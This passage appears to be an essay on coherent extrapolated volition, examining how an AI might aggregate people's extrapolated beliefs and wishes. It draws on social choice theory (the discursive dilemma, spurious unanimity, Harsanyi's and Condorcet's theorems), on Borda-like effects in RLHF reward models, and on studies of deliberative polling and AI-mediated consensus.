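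The person who grows up in this world believes in astrology, and she is right to, because the planets do determine what happens to people there. Her respect for evidence can't correct the researchers' mistake, even if she tests horoscopes carefully for centuries, because that mistake has shaped all the evidence she will ever see. She will therefore recommend astrology when she advises the real world.

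Yudkowsky wants people to have the AI's knowledge rather than the programmers', and an AI that could do physics would presumably notice that the planets have no astrological influence. So belief in astrology is unlikely to survive. But the critic is concerned with deeper assumptions, such as that the universe has a definite state at each moment, which changes according to laws. Researchers build this assumption into nearly every model they make. If it were wrong, they might not think to question it, and the people in their simulations could not discover the mistake.

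Extra knowledge also doesn't necessarily make anyone wiser. The same critic gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. If it had a floor plan of the whole Earth and a better way of planning routes, it would vacuum the whole Earth without evaluating whether clean floors are worth the effort. People sometimes do change their goals when they understand more, but nobody has a good theory of why.

Respect for evidence may depend partly on experience, since people often learn it by discovering that they were confidently wrong, as Fred does when he opens box A. If the AI inserts the knowledge that the diamond is in box B into its model of Fred, the modelled Fred chooses the right box without learning that lesson. He could learn it in a simulated life only if he made mistakes there, and the programmers would then have to decide how long to let him keep making them.

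### Agreement first, or extrapolation first

All of this assumes that the AI extrapolates people's preferences before it looks for agreement. Armstrong thinks it would be better to look for agreement first and then extrapolate, because in his view more extrapolation means less agreement.

Armstrong asks readers to imagine a fundamentalist Christian, a strong Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a utilitarian who wants to maximize total welfare. You can tell very little from their ideologies about whether they are rude or kind to people they meet, more about how they vote and which charities they support, and most about how each would redesign the universe with unlimited power. He says that in almost every case, the universe one of them considered paradise would be hell for the others.

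The clause "were more the people we wished we were" draws mainly on grand ideals of this kind. Armstrong thinks the clause about growing up together is an attempt to reconcile these ideals but only hides the difficulty. Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that extrapolating a person's wish to be better could make the result less predictable. If someone hasn't decided what kind of person to become, that decision may affect millions of other decisions.

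Armstrong would therefore first find the volition that people share as they are now, then extrapolate it. A commenter objects that everyday life makes people behave alike without making them value the same things. The Marxist and the libertarian may both wait their turn at the bakery because other customers would complain if they didn't.

Combining people's wishes before correcting them could cause serious problems when a false belief is popular. The AI would find that 80 of the clinic's 100 customers want the remedy, and would make that wish part of their shared volition before anyone had corrected it. If the AI kept only the wish, it would have no record of the beliefs that later knowledge could correct. It could keep the customers' reasons too, but 70 of them want a cure and 10 like the taste, so it would have to treat the two groups separately and would be back to extrapolating individuals.

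Under Armstrong's order, an AI could also discard a wish that people would come to share if they knew more. Suppose the customers are divided today over a rule that clinics must follow the evidence, but nearly all would support it if they understood medicine better. An AI that looked for agreement first would drop the rule and might never restore it.

Another commenter suggests a stricter test, in which the AI would act only on what a group wants now and would still want if its members understood as much as the AI does. The table compares the three approaches, assuming that knowledge changes the customers' minds in the ways just described.

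| Approach | Selling the remedy | Evidence rule that people would come to support |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate, then find agreement | Drops out | Kept |
| Find agreement, then extrapolate | Gets in, and may escape correction | Drops out |
| Require agreement both before and after | Drops out | Drops out |

Yudkowsky's order does best on both counts here, but only because knowledge brings the customers together. If knowledge divided them, as Armstrong expects it to divide people with grand ideals, all three approaches would drop the evidence rule. An AI that followed Armstrong's order and started from daily conduct would also find a great deal of respect for evidence, since believers and skeptics alike look before they cross the road and smell the milk before they drink it. That respect might not extend far beyond such everyday matters.

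Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong in the comments that the AI should change what its model of a fundamentalist Christian expects to happen, so that he anticipates the same results from each possible action as the AI does. It should not tell the model "God doesn't exist" and then record him screaming that it was wrong. Yudkowsky's first thought was that this approach would mostly eliminate thinking about grand ideals, except where those ideals would affect particular situations that people live through. When asked whether this had always been the plan, he said that he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly at the time, and that he was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges.

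A father may think that prayer alone will cure his daughter's infection. In the AI's model of him, he expects, as the AI does, that she will probably die without antibiotics and recover with them, so he sends for a doctor. The AI doesn't argue with him about God. His atheist neighbor would also send for a doctor, and they agree about the treatment while still disagreeing about religion.

This works because the father's belief affects what he expects to happen to his daughter. But Nimal's belief in rebirth makes almost no difference to anything he will live to see. If the AI corrected only people's expectations about situations they live through, he could still believe in rebirth at the end of the extrapolation, and his wish for schools to teach it as fact would reach the vote after all.

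## What the mathematics of combining beliefs and wishes allows

If Nimal's belief in rebirth survives the extrapolation, the AI has to combine his wishes with those of people who expect something else after death. An aggregation rule turns many people's beliefs or preferences into one collective belief or preference. Economists and philosophers have proved many results about these rules without assuming that anyone is foolish. A group's collective beliefs or preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent, and people can all want the same thing for reasons that can't all be sound.

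### Three consistent people, one inconsistent group

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chitra are deciding whether anyone has had a past life, and they vote on two premises. The first is that some children know facts about a dead stranger that they had no ordinary way of learning. The second is that only a past life could explain such knowledge. If both are true, some children have had past lives.

| | Children know such facts | Only a past life explains it | Some children have lived before |
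|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chitra | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben thinks the children may be telepathic, and Chitra thinks their parents coached them. All three people are consistent, but by majority vote the group accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

A group's majority votes on the premises of an argument can conflict with its majority vote on the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where a defendant might be liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Three judges could find against him if they voted on those two points, but for him if they voted directly on liability. In a more extreme example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution.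 Two think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think they can bear the loss, but nobody thinks all three. If the group decides by its votes on the premises, it gives up the pay rise even though every worker opposes doing so.

Other rules besides majority voting have this problem. List and Pettit consider any rule that allows every possible combination of consistent opinions, gives each voter the same influence, and treats all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict. They prove that no such rule can guarantee that the group reaches a verdict on every proposition, avoids contradictions, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted. The result holds even with two voters and two independent propositions, if the group must also judge whether both are true.

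So a group has to give something up. It could let one person decide, or it could vote only on the premises and deduce the rest. But people disagree about which propositions are the premises. Ana starts from premises about the children, while a firm skeptic starts from the conviction that nobody has lived before and infers that one of Ana's premises must be false.

Another way out, and the one CEV comes closest to, is to leave some questions undecided. List and Pettit report that if a group votes on k propositions and accepts only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the vote, it will never contradict itself. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all, and that member is consistent. With three propositions, the threshold is two thirds. Ana, Ben and Chitra never exceed two thirds on any proposition, so they decide nothing. With 100 propositions,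 the threshold is 99%, and people's opinions about death, medicine and schooling involve far more than 100 connected propositions. A group that needed near-unanimity on everything would rarely be able to act, though Yudkowsky would often prefer an AI that does nothing to one that forces an answer.

CEV doesn't ask people to vote on facts, so the dilemma is a bigger problem for schemes such as Goertzel's, which combine people's beliefs as well as their goals. But the dilemma can also arise in a vote on wishes. Suppose people vote on whether schools should teach only what the evidence supports, whether the evidence fails to support rebirth, and whether schools should stop teaching rebirth as fact. Majorities could accept each of the first two and reject the third.

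If the AI first told everyone what the evidence shows, that contradiction would disappear. Everyone who wanted schools to follow the evidence would then have to accept what it implies about rebirth, so if a majority supported the rule, a majority would also support applying it. But facts can't resolve a dilemma that involves only values. A majority might want courts to follow the evidence, and a different majority might want schools to meet the same standard as courts, while most people still wanted schools to be free to teach what they like.

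### Agreeing to fight

Two gentlemen are considering a duel at dawn, and either can back out. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. In this example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, each man puts his own chance of winning at 85% or more. If each puts it at 90%, he expects

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

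Both men prefer to fight. According to the Pareto principle, society should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do, so it should prefer the duel. But the men can't both have a 90% chance of winning. If they agreed that the first man would win with probability p, they would expect

first man: p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

second man: (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p

total: −4

One man gains 1 and the other loses 5, so the total is −4 whatever p is. Gilboa and colleagues say only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that society should forbid it.

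This is an example of what the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin named spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a rich neighbor. Some hope the neighbor's goods and people will end a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience, because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbor's businesses. An international organization will pay for the bridge if everyone agrees. Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organization no reason to build it, because the citizens want it for opposite reasons.

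Nobody in this example has to be irrational, and Mongin shows that such cases are common, at least in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. If two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many gambles that both would accept for opposite reasons.

Suppose that an AI could keep people alive indefinitely. Ruwan, who goes to Nimal's temple, objects because he expects to be reborn in a young body. Agnes objects because she expects to go to heaven. Suppose each of them values staying alive at 6, the afterlife they expect at 10, and anything else after death at 0. If each is 90% sure of that afterlife, dying naturally has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 for each of them. This is more than the 6 they assign to staying alive, so both oppose the AI's plan.

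They can't both be right about what happens to the dead. If they shared a probability r for rebirth and h for heaven, r + h could be at most 1. Together they could expect at most

10r + 10h ≤ 10

from dying, compared with 12 from staying alive. So at least one of them would want to live longer under any beliefs they could share, and both would if nothing happens after death. An AI that counted their objections before correcting their beliefs would find firm agreement against longer lives.

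### Harsanyi's theorem

When people do agree about the probabilities, there is a well-known argument for adding up their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that society does the same, and that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is too. He proved that society's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

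W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

The theorem holds because society's ranking can depend only on each person's expected utility. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two gambles offer, and society's must be halfway too. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities, possibly plus a constant, behaves this way for every such mixture. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, and Harsanyi needed a stronger condition to make them all positive.

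This bears on Yudkowsky's rule that agreement should be easier to block than to establish. The invented score for rebirth represented that rule by counting opposition twice. Suppose Ana likes plan A at strength 1 and Ben dislikes it at strength 1, and the reverse is true for plan B. If a coin decides between the plans, each of them expects 0, so both are indifferent between the coin and leaving things alone. But either plan scores 1 − 2 = −1, so an AI that used the score as its utility would refuse the coin even though nobody minds it. Yudkowsky might accept this for the sake of caution, but he couldn't use Harsanyi's theorem to defend the rule.

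Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, as they would for a fair coin. Mongin showed in 1995 that the theorem fails when people differ enough in both their beliefs and their tastes. In that case, if society maximizes expected utility and respects every unanimous strict preference, either its probabilities or its utilities must be identical to one person's. If society must also respect unanimous indifference, and side with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects, then in general no rule can meet all these conditions.

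The duel shows how the conflict arises. If society believes the first man will win with probability p and gives the two men weights w₁ and w₂, it values the duel at

w₁(6p − 5) + w₂(1 − 6p)

Both men want to fight, so this value has to be positive if society is to respect their agreement. With equal weights it is −4, so society would have to favor one man. Even if it were certain that the first man would win, it would value the duel at w₁ − 5w₂, so it would have to care about him more than five times as much as about the man he kills.

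### Which agreements should count

Economists have mostly responded by weakening the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would have society respect unanimity only for choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities, which excludes the duel. They prove that society's utilities are then a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities:

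P₀ = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ, where the weights add up to 1

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) also attribute the impossibility to spurious unanimity and restrict the principle to escape it.

It is possible to aggregate beliefs and wishes, but averaging is a poor way to find out what is true. Suppose everyone in a town thinks a remedy has between a 60% and a 90% chance of working, and the AI knows from trials that the chance is 2%. Any average of the townspeople's beliefs will be at least 60%. Respecting unanimous preferences only when people share the same tastes doesn't solve this problem. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, by Pivato and Tchouante (2024), shows that under a restriction of this kind, society's beliefs must still be a weighted average of individual beliefs if everyone maximizes expected utility. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective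 Decisions* (2025) describes a similar result for societies that consider several probabilities at once, where each probability must be a mixture of beliefs that people already hold. An AI that used the 2% figure would therefore have to overrule some preferences that everyone in the town shares, even though they all have the same goal of getting well.

Pivato and Tchouante also point out that averaging beliefs doesn't fit well with learning from evidence. The collective belief depends on whether we average before or after people see the evidence. Suppose one person gives a claim a 90% chance, another gives it 10%, and both then see evidence that is nine times as likely if the claim is true. The first person moves to about 99% and the second to 50%, for an average of about 74%. If we average first, we start at 50%, and the same evidence raises that to 90%.

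Averaging people's probabilities can also lose information they have. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white, and an observer wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who draws a white ball will put the chance of an even number at 10%, because the other person would have to draw white too. If both people say 10%, the average is 10%. But the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. The probability they agree on is misleading because neither knows what the other drew. The clause "had grown up farther together" might help, since people who talk can share what they know.

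Pivato and Tchouante argue more generally that there is no reason to expect one theorem to settle both what society should believe, which is a question about evidence, and what it should want, which is a question about ethics. They show how to separate the two questions by considering gambles whose chances people agree on even when they agree on little else. For example, two people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature will both say there is about one chance in ten that the eighth digit of a very precise reading is a 7. If society respects unanimity only for gambles that approach this kind of agreement, its utility must still be a weighted sum of people's utilities, but its beliefs can be anything.

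An AI running CEV needs this separation of beliefs from wishes because it is supposed to get its facts from the world and only its goals from people. If it gives everyone it models the same well-founded probabilities before it counts their wishes, every choice satisfies Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition, and Harsanyi's theorem applies. This favors Yudkowsky's order over Armstrong's, under which the AI might treat Ruwan and Agnes's opposition to longer lives as a shared value.

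This protection depends on how well the AI corrects people's beliefs. If it corrected only what people expect within their lives, as Yudkowsky's reply to Armstrong suggested, it could still count Ruwan and Agnes's spurious agreement.

The restricted principle also permits agreement based on a shared falsehood. If Agnes converted to Ruwan's religion, they would oppose longer lives for the same reason, and their agreement would no longer be spurious even if nobody is reborn. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test with the same limitation, which would count unanimity only if there is a single belief that would justify each person's preference if they all held it. The duel fails this test because the first man needs p to be above 5/6 and the second needs it to be below 1/6. A preference based on rebirth could pass, so CEV also needs the shared belief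 to be well founded.

The same test applies to agreement on CEV itself. In Yudkowsky's story, the al-Qaeda programmers and the atheist accept the procedure because each side expects it to vindicate them, so their agreement resembles the duel. But suppose each side values vindication at 1, refutation at −1, and a war over the AI at −3. If both sides gave themselves an even chance of vindication, each would expect 0 from CEV, which is better than war, so a shared belief would justify their agreement. If one side instead valued refutation at −20, a shared belief would justify agreement only if it gave that side at least about an 81% chance of vindication. The other side would still accept those odds, since it prefers even certain refutation to war. People who badly fear refutation may therefore have good reason to agree to CEV only while they remain confident.

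People with different aims also support the evidence rule. One person may want hospitals to follow the evidence to save his daughter, and another to keep her insurance cheap. Mongin considers a principle that would exclude their support, because it counts unanimity only if people agree on both the probabilities and the value of the outcomes, though he rejects it as insufficient because of cases like the urn. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would count their support, because the two disagree only about what they want. That seems right, since both can get what they want without either being mistaken.

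### When pooling makes a group wiser

A group can also be more reliable than any of its members if there is a fact for it to find. The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result in 1785. Suppose n people, where n is odd, vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up over every k greater than n/2

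where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The table gives the result for 101 voters.

| Chance that each voter is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% |
| 0.45 | 16% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 84% |
| 0.60 | 98% |

As more people vote, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% if each person's chance, p, is above 50%, and zero if p is below 50%. A little knowledge can therefore make a great difference. If it raised each person's accuracy from 45% to 55%, the majority in a large group would go from usually wrong to usually right.

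The theorem also gives a reason to vote on premises. Suppose a remedy will help a clinic's customers only if its trial was sound and the customers resemble the patients in the trial, and both premises are true. If each of 101 voters independently has a 55% chance of being right about each premise, independently of the other, only about 30% of them will accept both. A vote on the remedy itself will almost certainly reject it, while separate votes on the premises have about a 71% chance of getting both right. But if one premise is false, voting on premises is riskier, with about a 13% chance of approving a useless remedy.

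Voters' independence matters at least as much as their accuracy. Suppose everyone shares an intuition that helps on half of all questions, where each person is right 70% of the time, and misleads on the other half, where each is right 40% of the time. Each person's average accuracy is still 55%. But a majority of 101 voters is right almost every time when the intuition helps and about 2% of the time when it misleads, or about 51% overall, which is worse than a single voter. Adding more voters would make the majority even more likely to be wrong when the intuition misleads.

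Whether people survive death may be a question of this kind, if belief in survival comes from the way people imagine being dead. An AI could look for people who had learned to correct for that bias, but it would need other evidence to identify them.

The jury theorem supports a vote on values only if there is a fact about which values are right. If people simply want different things, a larger electorate shows more precisely what the majority wants but doesn't make the majority more likely to be right.

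### What the rules behind human feedback reward

Nobody runs CEV, but AI developers already combine the judgments of many people when they train language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the mathematics of what they do. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard formula for the predictions is

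P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. The method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one common standard. This is much like Condorcet's assumption, and it is reasonable when raters judge whether a sum is correct. It is less reasonable when they disagree about how an AI should talk to a grieving widow.

Halpern and colleagues show that when raters have different preferences, the method ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, provided it has unlimited data and can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The rule therefore favors widely acceptable answers over those a majority strongly supports, and critics have long complained that it rewards blandness.

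Suppose 100 raters rank three answers to the question of what happens when we die: (A) there is no good evidence that anything does, (B) many traditions offer hope, and (C) we are reborn. Seventy raters rank them A, B, C, and 30 rank them B, C, A. The table shows each answer's average share of the vote against the others, first with these three answers and then with a reworded copy of C that raters like exactly as much.

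| Answer | Three answers | With a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A, no good evidence | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B, many traditions offer hope | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| C, we are reborn | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Adding the copy changes the winner from the blunt answer (A) to the vague one (B), although no rater has changed their mind and 70% still prefer A to B. Everyone prefers B to C, so each copy of C gives B another unanimous win. Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical problem, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many similar versions, but somebody still has to define when two answers are similar.

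Many developers first reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a single majority label. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A would win under that rule, with or without the copy. How developers store the votes could therefore determine whether the model learns to give the blunt answer or the vague one.

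A reward model's scores can also go against a unanimous preference. In practice, training can't set each score separately, because the model calculates all of them from the same learned parameters. Suppose every rater prefers a correct dose to an incorrect one, but most comparisons in the data are about tone. If the model has too few parameters to represent both, the best overall fit may give the incorrect dose a higher score. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that this happens in some cases for a broad class of training methods, when scores are a linear function of an answer's features.

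CEV is supposed to consider how strongly people feel, which simple comparisons don't reveal. If half of the raters choose each answer, they might all be nearly indifferent, or they might be two groups that strongly disagree. With one comparison per rater, the data can look identical in both cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell these populations apart. How long a rater takes to decide can also provide some information about how strongly they feel.

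Some preferences don't fit on a single scale. A majority vote among three people, each with consistent preferences, can produce the same kind of circle as Arbital's pizza eater. This happens if one ranks the toppings onions, pineapple, mushrooms, another ranks them pineapple, mushrooms, onions, and the third ranks them mushrooms, onions, pineapple. Each topping then beats one rival and loses to the other by two votes to one. A newer method called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average, instead of forcing the results into a ranking. Here it would choose each topping a third of the time. The survey reports that this method also has the best possible guarantee against losing welfare when the AI sees only the usual kind of comparisons.

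Choosing at random is a fair way to settle a dispute about pizza, but an AI that divided its answers among three rival doses of a medicine would give most patients the wrong one. These voting rules take only a rater's choice as input, so they don't distinguish her taste from her mistake. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers confuse judgments about a particular norm with people's overall preferences. A rater might think one answer is more accurate and still choose another because it is kinder.

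Developers could avoid averaging by training a separate reward model for each group of people, or for each person. Halpern and colleagues describe several attempts to do this, but warn that a personalized AI may narrow the information people get and reinforce what they already believe. For example, Nimal and his skeptical neighbor could each have an AI that agreed with his own view of rebirth.

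## What has been observed when people's judgments were pooled

An AI might agree with Nimal about rebirth because the people who rated its answers liked being agreed with. Researchers have measured how often raters reward that kind of agreement, and others have measured how people's opinions change when they get better information and discuss it. These studies offer only indirect evidence about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), since nobody has ever extrapolated what humanity would want. They bear on whether people agree more as they learn and talk, as Yudkowsky expected, and on whether pooled approval favors true answers or pleasant ones.

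### A weekend in Dallas

America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019, is the nearest thing to a test of the clauses "knew more" and "had grown up farther together". In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants information and time for discussion, and then survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 526 registered voters from across the US met for a long weekend, while another 844 answered the same questions without attending.

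The participants received booklets, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave the strongest arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another, and could send questions to neutral fact-checkers. Nobody asked them to reach a joint decision, and each person rated the proposals privately from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor), so there was little pressure to go along with the group.

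Republicans and Democrats were deeply divided over 26 of the proposals. On each of these, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Democrats the other, and most members of each party leaned toward their party's end. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26, and the researchers counted 19 of these changes as statistically significant. The table gives some of the average ratings before and after.

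| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let people brought to the US illegally as children stay | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Accept fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
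| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Republicans came to support the trade agreement and Democrats became even more supportive of it, so people were not simply moving toward the middle. Democratic support for the newborns' bond fell from 62% to 21%, although a Democratic presidential candidate had made it a centerpiece of his campaign. Those who began at 0 or 10, the ends of the scale, moved inward on all 26 proposals. Any movement from there had to be inward, but they also moved significantly more than people in the control group who began at the same extremes.

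Democrats and Republicans also came to dislike each other less. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Yudkowsky hoped that hatreds would cancel out when an AI combined people's wishes. In Dallas they shrank before anyone combined the participants' wishes, which supports his case better than cancelling out would.

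Republicans and Democrats moved closer over the weekend but were still far from agreeing. Afterward, 48% of Republicans wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law, and 80% of Democrats opposed repeal, so an AI looking for strong agreement would not have found it on this issue.

Fishkin and colleagues think the parties moved because most people had previously heard only one side of these arguments. On the other 21 proposals, where the parties were less polarized, they moved significantly closer in only five cases, perhaps partly because they had less distance to cover. If their explanation is right, discussion changes people's views mainly by introducing arguments they haven't heard, and it may have much less effect on people who have heard them all, as the people CEV describes would have.

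The researchers recorded gains in knowledge as well as agreement, but there is no independent way to check which opinions on a refugee proposal are correct. The smaller gap between the parties therefore doesn't show that either had moved toward the truth. An error in the booklets that both sides accepted could have brought them together just as well.

Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received the information without the discussion barely changed their opinions. This supports Yudkowsky's decision to have the AI predict arguments and friendships as well as add knowledge. It is weaker evidence that knowledge itself has little effect, because someone can read a booklet without believing it, whereas the AI would change what its model of the person believes.

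### What lasted

The researchers surveyed the same people again ten months later, in July 2020. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a single left-right score. The scores had moved a long way back toward where they started, and when the researchers compared them with the control group's, the weekend's effect seemed to have disappeared.

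Shortly before the 2020 election, participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's. The control group favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, close to the actual result, while those who had gone to Dallas favored him by 28.2 points. Fishkin and colleagues say this is because the weekend had made participants more engaged in politics. The weekend may therefore have had a more lasting effect on people's involvement in politics than on the conclusions they reached.

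It isn't clear which of these opinions CEV should prefer. By July the participants had had ten more months to think, so their later views might be more considered. But they had also gone home to their usual friends and news during a bitter election campaign, and forgotten much of what they had learned. Fishkin and colleagues say that a public consultation should use people's judgments while the issues are still fresh. Yudkowsky could say something similar, since he would let the AI leave out influences that people consider worthless. Still, if people's views depend this much on the company they keep, an AI that chooses that company has a great deal of control over the answer.

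Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports that a later American poll also found many significant shifts toward agreement between the parties, on subjects such as voting access and Supreme Court reform.

### Philosophers after years of study

A weekend is too short to show what people would conclude after long reflection. Professional philosophers have spent years on questions about morality, death and knowledge, and they read one another's arguments. If reflection reliably led people to agree, philosophers' views should have converged at least somewhat.

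*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of philosophers. Of the 7,685 invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned toward some of the answers. The rest gave other answers, and respondents could choose more than one.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Would you choose immortality? | Yes, 45% | No, 41% |
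| If a machine replaces your body with a copy made of new matter, do you survive? | No, 40% | Yes, 35% |
| Which approach to ethics is right? | Virtue ethics, 37% | Duties and rules, 32%; consequences, 31% |
| What makes a life good for the person living it? | Certain things are good whether or not the person wants them, 53% | Getting what one wants, 19%; good experiences, 13% |
| Does God exist? | No, 67% | Yes, 19% |

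An AI that considered rebuilding Nimal after his death would need to know whether the result would be Nimal. Philosophers are almost evenly divided on a very similar question, and they also disagree about whether living forever would be worth choosing. Only 19% of them think a good life consists in getting what one wants, which is awkward for the view that people's wishes, even improved ones, are the final standard.

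Bourget and Chalmers had run an earlier survey of philosophers in 2009, so they could compare the answers of people who took both. Support for most positions changed by less than 2 percentage points in eleven years. This is a net figure, so individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out, but it does mean that the group didn't drift toward agreement. Among philosophers at comparable departments, some of the larger changes were toward views that most of them already held, and others were toward minority views, such as support for unconventional systems of logic.

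A defender of CEV could reply that philosophers work on unsettled questions, and that people tend to stop calling a question philosophy once study settles it. Philosophers also know less than a superintelligence would, and eleven years is a short time compared with a million. The survey covered mainly English-speaking academics, who may share habits of argument. These are good reasons not to treat the survey as a forecast, but it still counts modestly against the expectation that more thought is enough to produce agreement, especially since 70% of these philosophers think two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

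Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers' opinions and had no way to check which were correct. They say that these opinions might be some guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, but that it isn't clear whether philosophy does.

One answer is encouraging for people who worry about whether rationality would survive. The survey asked philosophers about the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give someone any experiences they liked while they lay in a tank believing it was all real. 13% would enter it and 77% would refuse. Those who would refuse may have reasons other than love of truth, such as wanting to write a book rather than just seem to write one. Someone can also refuse the machine for herself and still think it would be cruel to disturb the widow who expects to meet her husband again.

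### Letting an AI find the common ground

In Dallas, the researchers left participants to find any agreement themselves, but an AI can also look for it directly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that a Google DeepMind team introduced in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how people reach understanding through discussion.

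A small group considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member writes a short opinion. A language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses those rankings as ballots in an election. The members see the leading statements, vote on them and write criticisms of the winner. The system then uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the members vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

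The experiments involved 5,734 people, all UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements. Groups were also less divided after the discussion than before it. Tessler and colleagues add that the first statements represented majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval.

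This looks a little like a small-scale version of CEV, because the AI predicts what each person would accept and looks for overlap. But it predicts how people as they are now would react to a piece of text, not what they would want if they knew more.

Approval was also the measure of success here, and vague statements can win it. Suppose a group discusses whether a clinic may advertise a remedy that failed its trials. The statement "patients deserve honest information and the freedom to choose their own treatment" could please almost everyone. The clinic's owner and its critics would both sign it without learning whether the advertisement is allowed. Such a statement could win the election because the second model predicts approval and doesn't check facts.

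Later researchers have mostly asked whether agreement is the right target and whether people would use such a system. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's 2025 objection that an AI that searches for consensus may work against deliberation, in which people are supposed to reason freely. Volpe notes that Habermas himself never said discussion should aim at consensus. In the same year, Palomo Hernández argued that choosing what the system optimizes, what it learns from and how it combines opinions already implies a view of what discussion is for. A programmer who writes the first version of CEV has to make the same three choices.

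*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also describes a study which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by an AI, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. They hadn't seen any of the AI's work, so their reluctance might fade with experience. It still matters for CEV, because people may reject a procedure before seeing its results.

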